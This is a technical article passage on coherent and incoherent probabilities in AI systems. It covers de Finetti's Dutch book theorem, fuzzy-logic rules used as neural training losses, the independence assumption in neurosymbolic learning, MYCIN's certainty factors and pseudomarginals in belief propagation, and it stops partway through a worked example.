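# Continuous truth values and incoherent probabilities in AI systems

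## When a set of probabilities is possible, and when it is not

In ordinary logic a statement is either true or false. Many reasoning systems, from the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s to present-day language models, instead assign each statement a number between 0 and 1. The number may be a credence, which is how strongly a person or system believes the statement. It may also come from a continuous relaxation, a mathematical method that replaces a choice between 0 and 1 with any value in that range. Such numbers are convenient because a program can compare them and adjust them in small steps. But statements are logically related, and a system that picks its numbers one at a time can easily violate those relations. It might give 80% to "it will snow tomorrow" and 30% to "there will be snow or rain tomorrow". No state of the world makes the first statement true and the second false,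 so no reasonable state of uncertainty fits these numbers.

In 1931, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave an exact criterion for which sets of probabilities are possible. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, worked out a version of it for artificial intelligence programs whose rules and data were uncertain.

### Worlds as corner points

A world is a logically possible assignment of true or false to every statement under discussion. If the only statements are A and B, and they have no logical connection, there are four worlds: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, with the value of A first, these worlds are the points (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), which are the corners of a square.

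Now let A be "it will snow" and B be "there will be snow or rain", so that A implies B. The corner (1,0) would mean snow without precipitation, which is impossible, so only three corners remain.

Someone who does not know which of the three worlds is actual can spread probability over them, say 0.2 on (1,1), 0.5 on (0,1) and 0.3 on (0,0). The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true, so here P(A) = 0.2 and P(B) = 0.7. The point (0.2, 0.7) is an average of the three points, weighted by the probabilities of their worlds. Every way of spreading the probability gives such an average, and together these averages fill the triangle whose corners are the three points. This triangle is called the convex hull of the points. In the plane, a convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

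*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) calls a list of credences coherent when a single probability distribution produces all of them. The set of all coherent assignments to a given list of statements, called the coherent set, is therefore the convex hull of the worlds. For snow and precipitation, it is the triangle. A continuous relaxation that treats each value separately allows the whole square, half of which lies outside the triangle. The pair (0.8, 0.3) from the weather example is in the incoherent half. Each number is acceptable on its own, so a single answer to an ordinary question never reveals incoherence.

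With more statements, the coherent set can shrink to a small part of what a relaxation allows. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*, gives the example of three statements: Brazil will win the next World Cup, Spain will win it, and France will win it. If the statements were unconnected, there would be eight possible worlds, the corners of a cube. Because two teams cannot both win, only four of these worlds are possible: one for each country and one in which another team wins. Their convex hull contains exactly the assignments whose three numbers sum to at most 1, and it fills one sixth of the cube.

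The rules of the tournament, not the laws of logic, forbid two winners here. The list of worlds therefore depends on knowledge of the subject and can be wrong. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, points out that including a false relation makes a test reject the wrong thing, while omitting a true one only makes the test less strict. The list can also be very long, since L statements can have up to 2^L worlds, and deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is in general as hard as the satisfiability problem of logic.

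### The basic rules

The familiar rules of probability describe such shapes. A statement and its negation have only two possible worlds, (1,0) and (0,1). Their convex hull is the line segment between them, and every point on it satisfies the complement rule, P(A) + P(not A) = 1. The triangle for "A implies B" contains exactly the points of the square with P(A) ≤ P(B), so a statement can never be more probable than something it implies.

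In a partition, a list of cases of which exactly one is true, each world is a point with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The coordinates of any weighted average of these points sum to 1. Additivity also follows: when some of the cases make up a broader statement, their probabilities must sum to the probability of that statement. For example, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must sum to the probability of "rainy". In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) describe a case where a language model's probabilities broke this rule. They asked for the probabilities that a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations, would fall between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, and between −1 and 1. The model answered 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167. The first two sum to 0.7833, about three percentage points less than the third.

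Adding a conjunction adds a third dimension. Hess and Levine list the four worlds for "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy" as (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). Their convex hull is a tetrahedron, and each of its four faces corresponds to one inequality. The probability of the conjunction is at least 0, at most P(warm), at most P(rainy), and at least P(warm) + P(rainy) − 1. If warm has probability 0.7 and rainy has 0.6, the conjunction can have any probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The lower limit is above 0 because the two probabilities add up to more than 1, so the statements must overlap.

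Nilsson used the same construction to study how uncertain premises affect a simple deduction. Q follows from P and "P implies Q". If these premises have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, then coherence requires the probability of Q to lie between 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 and 0.8. De Finetti proved the general result, which he named the fundamental theorem of probability. Given coherent probabilities for some events, the possible probabilities of any further event form a closed interval, which may be a single point.

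### De Finetti's theorem and the Dutch book

Probabilities are coherent, by definition, if they come from a distribution over worlds. De Finetti gave forecasters a practical reason to care about coherence by connecting it to losing money. Mundici explains the setting with a lottery manager who sells tickets that each pay one euro if Spain wins the World Cup. The manager considers the price fair, so he is equally willing to buy tickets at that price. A credence is thus treated as a price at which its holder will take either side of a bet.

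Suppose a forecaster states P(A) = 0.7 and P(not A) = 0.6. A bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on A for 0.70 and a ticket on not-A for 0.60. Selling both brings in 1.30. Exactly one of the tickets wins, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.30, whatever happens. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that loses them money in every world. Had the two numbers summed to less than 1, the bettor would have bought both tickets instead. (Per unit staked the profit is 0.15, and that figure can serve as a measure of how incoherent the numbers are.)

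By de Finetti's theorem, any numbers between 0 and 1 assigned to a finite list of events are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them.

To prove this, let q be the list of stated prices and s the list of the bettor's stakes, negative where the bettor sells. In a world w, the forecaster's balance is the sum of s(q − w) over all the events. If q is coherent, it is a weighted average of the worlds. Averaging the balance over the worlds with the same weights gives zero, and numbers that average to zero cannot all be negative, so no Dutch book exists. If q lies outside the convex hull, a line (or, with more events, a plane) separates it from all the worlds. The coefficients of that line are stakes at which the forecaster loses in every world. According to *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018), de Finetti himself interpreted the theorem geometrically.

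For the pair (0.8, 0.3), the separating line runs parallel to the diagonal of the square. This line corresponds to selling the ticket on snow for 0.80 and buying the ticket on precipitation for 0.30, which puts the bettor 0.50 ahead. If it snows, the two payouts cancel. If it only rains, the bettor gains another 1. If it stays dry, neither ticket pays.

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether the Dutch book theorem shows that incoherence is irrational, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects the objections. People with incoherent probabilities are certain to lose only if they accept the bets, which they can decline. They would also be certain to gain if the other bettor took the wrong side of each bet. A more serious objection is that any credence below 1 in a provable statement exposes its holder to a sure loss, even though 0.5 may be sensible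 for someone who has no idea whether the statement is provable.

None of these objections undermines the equivalence itself, which is what matters for judging an AI system. Andrews and Sarkar note that nobody can trade against the forecasts they studied, and treat the profit purely as a measure of incoherence. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, stresses how useful the "if and only if" is. An evaluator can look for a Dutch book without knowing how any event turned out, and if there is none, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. The guarantee covers only the questions the evaluator asked, so adding another related question can expose a contradiction, although it can never remove one.

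### Credence and degree of truth

A value of 0.6 can also express partial truth instead of uncertainty. Fuzzy logic, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, assigns such values to vague statements like "Petr is young" or "Carles is tall", with 0 for total falsity and 1 for total truth. If everyone knows that Carles is 1.78 metres tall, "Carles is tall" may still be true only to degree 0.6, even though there is nothing left to find out about his height. By contrast, a credence of 0.6 that a man behind a closed door is taller than 1.80 metres would change to 0 or 1 once he was measured.

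Degrees of truth also combine differently from probabilities. In fuzzy logic, the degrees of the parts determine the degree of the compound. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) illustrate why probabilities do not work this way with the statement that the sun shines at noon tomorrow and it rains at midnight. The separate probabilities of sun and rain do not determine the probability of both, because the events may depend on each other. In the tetrahedron, likewise, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 for the parts allow a range of values for the compound. *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* concludes from the weather example that degrees of truth cannot be read as probabilities or as degrees of belief.

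Terminology in AI can obscure the difference between degrees of truth and credences. Nilsson calls the probability of a sentence its "truth value", but in his system every sentence is either true or false in each world, so these probabilities are credences.

A system can use both degrees of truth and probabilities. For example, someone who hasn't measured Carles might be unsure to what degree he is tall. *Encoding de Finetti's coherence within Lukasiewicz logic and MV-algebras* (2023) covers this case for Łukasiewicz logic, a standard fuzzy logic, where de Finetti's criterion applies almost unchanged. Each possible situation now gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and a bet on a statement pays out that degree. The set of coherent probability assignments is again the convex hull of the possible points.

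### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherence concerns how a forecaster's probabilities fit one another, which is separate from how well they fit the world. One test of their fit with the world is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the example of a forecaster for whom, in the long run, 30% of the events assigned a probability of 30% occur. Real forecasters can be badly calibrated. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), rain fell on only half of the occasions to which the forecasters had given a probability of 80% or more.

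A coherent forecaster can be wrong every time. Suppose a forecaster in a desert where it never rains announces 100% for rain and 0% for no rain each day. The numbers sum to 1, and no Dutch book exists against the forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar give the similar example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, someone who revises credences by the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated. This doesn't guarantee that they will be, because the expectation is based on their own probabilities. The desert forecaster expects to be well calibrated because they are certain it will rain.

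Conversely, calibrated probabilities can be incoherent. Kato gives an example, adapted here to weather. Suppose it rains every second day. Asked about rain, a system answers 100% on wet days and 0% on dry ones. Asked separately about no rain, it answers 50% every day. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, since "no rain" is true on half of the days. But the two probabilities sum to 1.5 on wet days and 0.5 on dry days, when they should always sum to 1.

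Kato shows that calibration does imply coherence on average. Over many days, the answers about rain and the answers about no rain each average 0.5, so the averages obey the complement rule. A violation that remains after averaging is therefore evidence of miscalibration, even when nobody has recorded the outcomes. Kato cites an audit of Jev, a commercial decision model, whose probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on average. The frequencies with which these labels are right can sum to at most 1, so the probabilities for at least one label must be miscalibrated.

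Calibration leaves open how useful a forecast is. On the alternating days, a forecaster who always gives rain 50% is as well calibrated as one who calls every day correctly. The Brier score separates them. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. The constant forecaster scores 0.25, the one who is always right scores 0, and the desert forecaster scores 1, the worst possible result. (Brier's original formula added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2, twice the modern figures.)

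Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and his score has this property. Someone who believes an event has probability p and states q expects a penalty of p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which equals p(1−p) + (q−p)². Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero only when q = p.

Squared differences can be misleading near 0% and 100%. Changing a forecast from 1% to 2% hardly affects the Brier score, although it doubles the fair price of a bet. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), put more distance between probabilities near the ends of the scale. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 1% and 99% have about −4.6 and 4.6. Moving from 1% to 2% changes the log-odds by 0.70, almost the same as moving from 33% to 50%. Under the complement rule, the log-odds of a statement and its negation sum to zero. Log-odds are minus infinity at 0% and infinity at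 100%, so no finite step leads from 99.9% to 100%.

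## Computing the truth value of a compound statement from its parts

Fuzzy logic works out the value of "A and B" from the values of A and B alone, so a program can store one number for each basic statement and calculate the rest. Researchers have often applied the same formulas to credences, such as a neural network's 80% confidence that a picture shows a 7, but no formula of this kind can give the right credence in every case.

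### Three sets of rules

In the table, a and b are the values of A and B.

| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | min(a, b) | ab | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| A or B | max(a, b) | a + b − ab | min(1, a + b) |
| not A | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| if A then B | max(1 − a, b) | or-based: 1 − a + ab; ratio-based: 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | min(1, 1 − a + b) |

All these formulas agree with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1, but they differ for values in between. If A has the value 0.7 and B has 0.6, "A and B" gets 0.6 under the Gödel rule, 0.42 under the product rule and 0.3 under the Łukasiewicz rule.

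The product column has two versions of "if". The or-based version treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B". The ratio-based version gives the largest number up to 1 whose product with a is at most b. For Łukasiewicz, both approaches give the same formula.

### Turning a constraint into a training signal

A neural network learns through small changes to its internal weights. The training program calculates a loss, which measures how badly the network is doing, and uses the gradient of the loss to find changes that reduce it. A constraint that is either satisfied or violated has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't affect whether it is satisfied. Once formulas from the table replace its "and", "or" and "if", the constraint has a value that can rise or fall slightly with each change.

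*Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) illustrates the method with handwritten digits. One network recognises single digits, and another looks at two pictures and predicts the last digit of their sum. The second network learns from constraints such as "if the first picture shows 3 and the second shows 4, the sum is 7", rather than from labelled sums.

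Suppose the networks give these three statements 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Under the product rule the premise has the value 0.72, and the ratio-based "if" gives the constraint 0.5/0.72, or about 0.69. The loss is the negative logarithm of this value, about 0.36. Training can reduce the loss by raising the 0.5, as intended, but also by making the first network less sure of the digits, so the networks need some labelled digits as well.

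A labelled data set fits the same scheme because it amounts to one long conjunction, such as "picture 1 shows a 3, and picture 2 shows an 8, and so on". The product rule multiplies the truth values of these statements, and the negative logarithm of that product is the sum of their negative logarithms. This sum is cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers.

There are other ways to train a network with logic besides these formulas. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that call an ordinary logic solver, which has no gradient, and use its answers to work out how to adjust the network.

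### Why no such rule can reproduce probability

Let A be "the coin lands heads", with probability 0.5. Then "not A" also has probability 0.5. "A and A" means the same as A, so its probability must be 0.5. "A and not A" is impossible, so its probability must be 0. A rule that uses only the values of the parts receives the pair (0.5, 0.5) in both cases and must return the same number. That number will be wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one case.

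When both parts of an "and" statement have the value 0.5, the Gödel rule returns 0.5, which is the correct probability of "A and A". The Łukasiewicz rule returns 0, which is correct for "A and not A". The product rule returns 0.25, which is wrong for both statements but would be correct for two separate fair coins both landing heads.

The rules lack information about how much the statements overlap. As the tetrahedron for "warm and rainy" showed, the probability of "A and B" can be anything from max(0, a + b − 1) to min(a, b).

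The Gödel rule therefore gives the upper bound on the probability of "A and B", and the Łukasiewicz rule gives the lower bound. The bounds are equal only if A or B has probability 0 or 1. Otherwise, the probabilities of A and B do not determine the probability of "A and B". The probability of "A or B" is a + b minus the probability of "A and B", so for "A or B" the Gödel rule gives the lower bound and the Łukasiewicz rule gives the upper bound.

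The product rule is exact when A and B are independent. Marra and colleagues use the example of a network that receives the probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 for two events. If the events are independent, both occur with probability 0.14, but if we don't know how they are related, any value from 0 to 0.2 is possible. Longer conjunctions allow an even wider range. For ten statements with probability 0.9 each, the Łukasiewicz rule gives 0, the product rule 0.35 and the Gödel rule 0.9, and all three answers are coherent.

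### Tautologies that score below 1

A tautology is true in every world, so its only coherent probability is 1. Medina Grespan and colleagues used this fact to compare the sets of rules, by calculating the average value that each set gives a tautology as the values of its parts range evenly from 0 to 1.

Under the or-based product rule, "if A then A" has the value 1 − a + a². At a = 0.5 this is 0.75, so a bettor could pay 0.75 for a ticket that is certain to pay 1. The average over all values of a is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The rule errs because it multiplies a by itself, as if the two occurrences of A were independent statements. The ratio-based rule gives "if A then A" the correct value of 1.

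Medina Grespan and colleagues list results for 16 tautologies, including the axioms of a standard proof system and laws from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. The Łukasiewicz rules had the highest average, or tied for it, on all 16, and averaged exactly 1 on 12. The ratio-based product rules averaged exactly 1 on eight, and the other two sets of rules did so on none. The Łukasiewicz rules averaged below 1 on "A if and only if (A and A)", because they give "A and A" the value 0 when A has the value 0.5.

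The researchers then trained networks with each set of rules on two tasks. In the digit task, the networks had to predict products as well as sums. In the other task, they had to divide sentences into noun phrases, verb phrases and so on, under constraints such as "a verb phrase cannot continue a noun phrase". The table gives the results for the smallest amounts of labelled data, 1,000 digits and a tenth of the sentences. F1 measures accuracy, with a maximum of 100.

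| Rules | "A or not A" | "A if and only if (A and A)" | Sums and products correct | Phrases, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.75 | 0.75 | 87.3% | 70.8 |
| Product, or-based | 0.83 | 0.69 | 76.9% | 79.7 |
| Product, ratio-based | 0.83 | 0.50 | 88.0% | 80.1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0.75 | 75.9% | 76.8 |

The Łukasiewicz rules preserve tautologies best but did worst at arithmetic because of their gradient. A Łukasiewicz conjunction of n statements has the value 0 unless the statements' average value is more than (n − 1)/n. With 100 training examples, the network's average confidence in the correct labels would have to be above 99% for the value to exceed 0. An untrained network is far less confident than that, so small changes to its weights leave the value at 0 and it learns nothing.

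The researchers could train with these rules only by replacing the conjunction with a plain sum, and the Gödel rules worked only after a first phase of training with the ratio-based product rules. The results in the table therefore partly reflect these workarounds. The ratio-based product rules needed no workaround and did best overall, although the Gödel rules were slightly ahead on sums and products with 5,000 labelled digits (91.1% against 90.8%).

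A simpler method did better still on the digit task. The researchers first trained the digit recogniser alone, then used its predictions to label the sums and products for the other networks. With 25,000 labelled digits and the product rule, this raised accuracy on sums and products from 91.8% to 93.0%. A rule's success in training is poor evidence that its outputs are sound probabilities. The ratio-based product rules gave "A if and only if (A and A)", which is always true, the lowest score of all.

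### The independence assumption

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network, which interprets raw data such as images, with explicit logical rules. Many of them avoid the errors above by assigning probabilities to whole worlds. The network first gives each basic statement a probability. To get the probability of a world, the system multiplies together the probability of each statement that is true there and one minus the probability of each statement that is false. It then adds up the probabilities of the worlds that satisfy the constraint. The negative logarithm of this total is the semantic loss.

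With this method every tautology gets 1 and every contradiction gets 0. All the probabilities come from one distribution over worlds, so they are coherent. But the multiplication assumes that the statements are independent given the network's input. This assumption means that n statements need only n numbers, while a full distribution needs one for each of 2^n worlds. It also limits which states of uncertainty the system can represent.

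If the network gives A the probability a and B the probability b, the constraint "exactly one of A and B is true" holds with probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. This falls short of 1 by ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Neither term can be negative, so the constraint is certain to hold only when both terms are zero, which happens only at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the square of possible values for (a, b).

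A system that knows that exactly one of A and B is true, but has no evidence about which, should assign probability 0.5 to each of the two permitted worlds. A and B then each have probability 0.5, and the constraint has probability 1. A model that treats A and B as independent, with the same probabilities for each, assigns 0.25 to each of the four possible worlds, so the constraint has probability only 0.5. Minimising the semantic loss pushes this model towards certainty in one of the permitted worlds, even if the data favours neither.

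*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proved a general version of this result. An independent model satisfies a constraint with certainty only if the statements it has fixed at 0 or 1 are enough to guarantee the constraint. For example, if a traffic light must not show red and green together, the model has to be certain that red is off or certain that green is off. The best solutions can also be far apart, as the two corners are, and a network can move from one to the other only by passing through worse solutions.

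One possible answer is to start with independent probabilities and then condition on the constraint. If red and green each have probability 0.5, ruling out "both" leaves the other three worlds equally likely, which reasonably expresses uncertainty. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that training undoes this, because the semantic loss falls as the model gives the constraint more probability before conditioning.

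The Łukasiewicz rules do not force such a choice. They give "not both" the value 1 exactly when the probabilities of red and green sum to at most 1, which is also the condition for those probabilities to be coherent with the constraint. But a value of 1 does not mean that the model rules out "both". A model that treats red and green as independent, with a probability of 0.5 each, still gives "both" a probability of 0.25.

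### Is independence really the problem?

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) blamed the training data instead. The 2024 analysis used only examples that satisfy the constraint, whereas the original semantic loss also covers examples that violate it. They tested this on the traffic light, representing each light with a picture of a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off. With both kinds of example, an independent model learned to recognise each light almost perfectly, although it never saw labels for individual lights. Without the violating examples, it predicted that both lights were off whatever the pictures showed.

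They also pointed out that independent choices can produce dependent statements if the rules connect them. For example, a system can represent "exactly one of A and B" with a hidden coin toss and the rules that A is true on heads and B is true on tails. The toss is a single independent choice, but the system assigns probability 1 to the constraint and 1/2 to each of A and B.

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) accepts the point about hidden choices but notes that the standard benchmarks fix the rules in advance, without such additions. It also argues that the traffic light is too easy a test, because each violation shows two lights that are both on, so the network can learn from it what "on" looks like.

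Their own test used pairs of pictures of 0 and 1, labelled only "same" or "different". A network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all of these labels right. This is a reasoning shortcut, a solution that gives correct answers for the wrong reasons. An independent model learned to predict the labels in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it swapped the digits. It was almost completely confident each time. Its calibration error on the digits, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 55 percentage points.

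Shortcuts can be dangerous when a system reuses what it has learned. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians, and learns to classify pedestrians as red lights. The mistake does no harm until someone installs the system in an emergency vehicle, which is allowed to drive through red lights and so could fail to stop for pedestrians.

A network with a separate output for each combination of digits can represent uncertainty between the two readings. Van Krieken and colleagues trained such a network with a loss that rewards an even spread over the permitted combinations. Its calibration error fell to 7 points, and it still predicted over 99% of the labels correctly. But on the traffic light it identified only 76% of the digits, while the independent model identified almost all.

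Dropping the independence assumption was not enough by itself. A model that predicted the second digit conditional on the first also had a calibration error of 55 points when trained with the ordinary semantic loss. A model that assumes independence cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, but a model that can represent it still needs training that encourages it to do so.

Marra and colleagues conclude that independence is a modelling choice, that many neurosymbolic systems do without it, and that the 2025 results apply only to models that assume it. This seems right, and it means that users need to know how a system was built before trusting its confidence.

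### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN was a 1970s expert system that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections. Its creators, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, wanted to avoid the unrealistic independence assumptions that probabilistic programs made at the time. They gave each rule of the form "if evidence, then hypothesis" a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much the evidence changes belief in the hypothesis. If two pieces of evidence support the same hypothesis with factors x and y, MYCIN combines them into x + y − xy, the product rule for "or".

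Heckerman's overview *The Certainty-Factor Model* (posted in 2016) gives the example of Mr. Holmes, whose neighbours telephone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Dr. Watson's call has a certainty factor of 0.5 because he is a practical joker, and Mrs. Gibbons, who is more reliable, has 0.9 for hers. Together the calls support "the alarm is ringing" with a factor of 0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95.

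Shortliffe and Buchanan also defined certainty factors in terms of probabilities, but their combining rule did not follow from the definition. In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1985) showed that under the definition, the order of the evidence affects the resulting probability. Starting from a probability of 0.4, two pieces of evidence with factors of 0.7 and −0.5 lead to 0.41 if the favourable evidence comes first and 0.76 if it comes second.

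Heckerman therefore looked for another meaning of certainty factors that would make the combining rule correct, and found one based on the likelihood ratio λ. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a positive certainty factor stands for (λ − 1)/λ, Watson's 0.5 corresponds to λ = 2 and Mrs. Gibbons's 0.9 to λ = 10. Multiplying these ratios gives λ = 20, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.95, the same value MYCIN calculates.

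But multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the calls are independent both when the alarm is ringing and when it is not. Suppose that before the calls, Holmes gives the alarm a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Two independent calls raise the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. If Mrs. Gibbons is repeating what Watson told her, her call adds no evidence, and the correct probability is about 2%. MYCIN's formula gives 0.95 in both cases. Heckerman describes the same error with news reports that thousands of people died at Chernobyl, which the formula counts separately even if they all come from one source.

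MYCIN's rules for combining certainty factors were meant to avoid independence assumptions, but they made stronger ones. Evidence can rarely satisfy these assumptions when there are three or more competing hypotheses. *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1987) illustrates this with three jars of jelly beans. One jar holds a black bean and a white bean, another holds two white beans, and the third holds two black beans. Someone draws beans from an unknown jar, putting each one back. If the first bean is black, the probability that the jar is the mixed one stays at one third, so "black" should have a factor of 0 for that jar. If a black bean follows a white one, the jar must be the mixed one, so the factor should be 1. MYCIN allows only one factor per if-then rule, so it can't represent both cases.

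MYCIN also used the Gödel rules for conditions containing "and" or "or", and Heckerman showed that these rules conflict with the independence that its combining formula requires. The program still matched human experts in its creators' tests, but Heckerman concluded that its hidden assumptions rarely hold in practice. He and Shortliffe later reviewed the model's limitations in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*.

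The belief networks in that title are diagrams in which arrows connect each variable to those that directly depend on it. For Holmes's alarm, which an earthquake can also set off, the network stores four probabilities of ringing, one for each combination of burglary and earthquake. News of an earthquake can then correctly make a burglary less likely, because the earthquake is another explanation for the noise. A network needs more numbers than a list of rules, but it makes the independence assumptions visible, since each one corresponds to an arrow that the designer left out.

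## Probabilities that agree pairwise but fit no joint distribution

A belief network defines one probability distribution over worlds, so any probabilities calculated exactly from it are coherent. But exact calculation is often too slow, because there are so many worlds. Many programs therefore work only with the probabilities of single variables and pairs of variables, and make sure that these agree with each other. Even when they all agree, there may be no distribution over worlds that fits them.

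### Three votes that all differ

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl will each vote yes or no on a proposal. A system gives each of them a probability of 0.5 of voting yes, and treats every pair as certain to vote differently. Its table for Ana and Ben looks like this:

| | Ben votes yes | Ben votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Ana votes yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ana votes no | 0.5 | 0 |

This is a valid table. Its entries sum to 1, its rows give Ana a probability of 0.5 for each vote, and its columns do the same for Ben. The tables for the other two pairs are identical, so all three tables agree on the probabilities of each person's vote. But three people with two options cannot all vote differently, so at most two of the three pairs can disagree. The three disagreement probabilities can therefore sum to at most 2 under any joint distribution, and here they sum to 3.

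For each of the three pairs, a bettor can sell the system a ticket for 1 that pays 1 if the pair differs. The bettor collects 3 and pays out at most 2, a sure profit of at least 1/3 per unit staked. Selling only two of the tickets does not guarantee a profit, because any two of the pairs can differ at the same time.

Less extreme probabilities can also fail to fit a joint distribution. Suppose Ana and Ben differ with probability 20%, Ben and Carl with 20%, and Ana and Carl with 80%. Whenever Ana and Carl differ, Ben must differ from one of them, so Ana and Carl can differ with probability at most 40%.

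*Efficiently Searching for Frustrated Cycles in MAP Inference* (Sontag, Choe and Li, 2012) states that in one full trip around any cycle of yes/no variables, the value must change an even number of times. Both limits follow from this rule. If each vote is yes with probability 0.5, the pairwise checks allow the three disagreement probabilities to be anywhere in a cube. The coherent combinations form a tetrahedron that fills one third of the cube.

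### The local and marginal polytopes

A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, such as the triangle and tetrahedron in the first section. The definitions of the two polytopes that matter here use a graph with a node for each variable and an edge for each pair of variables that has a table.

The marginal polytope is the coherent set for the single and pair probabilities, and its corners are the worlds. The local polytope contains every list in which no entry is negative, each table sums to 1, and each table's rows and columns sum to the probabilities of the single variables. Wainwright, Jaakkola and Willsky (2005), in *MAP estimation via agreement on trees*, call these lists pseudomarginals because they look like the marginals (the single and pair probabilities) of a distribution that may not exist. Every coherent list is in both polytopes, but the three voters' tables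 are only in the local one.

Programs use these shapes to search for the most probable world. For example, a program that separates a picture's foreground from its background labels each pixel as one or the other. It gives points for labels that suit the pixel's colour and for neighbouring pixels with matching labels, and looks for the labelling with the highest total. The average score of a distribution over labellings is a linear function of its single and pair probabilities. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so maximising over the marginal polytope would find the best world.

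The marginal polytope is hard to specify in a program. If widely believed conjectures about computation are true, the number of inequalities required grows faster than any polynomial in the number of variables. The local polytope requires only four inequalities per edge for yes/no variables. With 20 variables and a table for each of the 190 pairs, that makes 760 inequalities, even though there are over a million worlds.

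However, the local polytope has extra corners, with fractional coordinates, that are not worlds. Suppose a labelling of the three voters earns one point for each pair whose votes differ. The best worlds score 2, but the local polytope has a corner that scores 3, where every vote has probability 0.5. This 0.5 is not a credence about how Ana will vote, because it comes from a combination of probabilities that no world or mixture of worlds can match. The score of 3 is only an upper limit on what a real labelling can achieve.

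A solution made up entirely of zeros and ones is a world, and it must be a best one because nothing in the larger polytope scores higher. For example, if the voters earned points for agreeing instead, "all yes" and "all no" would both score 3, the maximum in either polytope.

Wainwright and colleagues show that the relaxation is always exact when the graph is a tree, a graph with no cycles. For example, without the table for Ana and Carl, we can draw Ana's vote from her own probabilities, then Ben's from the Ana–Ben table given Ana's vote, and then Carl's from the Ben–Carl table given Ben's. This defines a distribution over worlds that reproduces both tables. The same procedure works for every tree because each new variable has an edge to only one earlier variable. In this example, it always gives Ana and Carl the same vote, which contradicts the table that was removed.

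### Evidence that travels in circles

Judea Pearl developed belief propagation in the 1980s to calculate the probability of each variable without listing all the worlds. Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, describes a version in which neighbouring variables exchange messages. Each message is a pair of numbers that expresses how strongly the evidence at one variable favours yes or no at the next. The algorithm works as follows:

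1. All messages start out neutral.
2. To calculate the message from X to Y, the program multiplies the evidence about X by the latest messages to X from its other neighbours, leaving out Y's.
3. It multiplies the result by the strength of the link between each value of X and each value of Y, adds up over the values of X, and rescales the result to sum to 1.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for all links until the messages stop changing. The belief about X is then the evidence about X multiplied by all the messages to X, again rescaled.

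Step 2 leaves out Y's message so that evidence from Y does not go straight back to Y. On a tree, the evidence has no other route back, so the final beliefs are exact. On a graph with cycles, where the method is called loopy belief propagation, the evidence can return by another route, and the algorithm counts it again as if it were new.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl tend to agree, so that the link between each pair has strength 0.9 for equal votes and 0.1 for different ones. The only evidence is a remark by Ana that favours yes by 2 to 1. The correct probability that she votes yes is 2/3, because the links favour neither yes nor no and so add no evidence about her vote.

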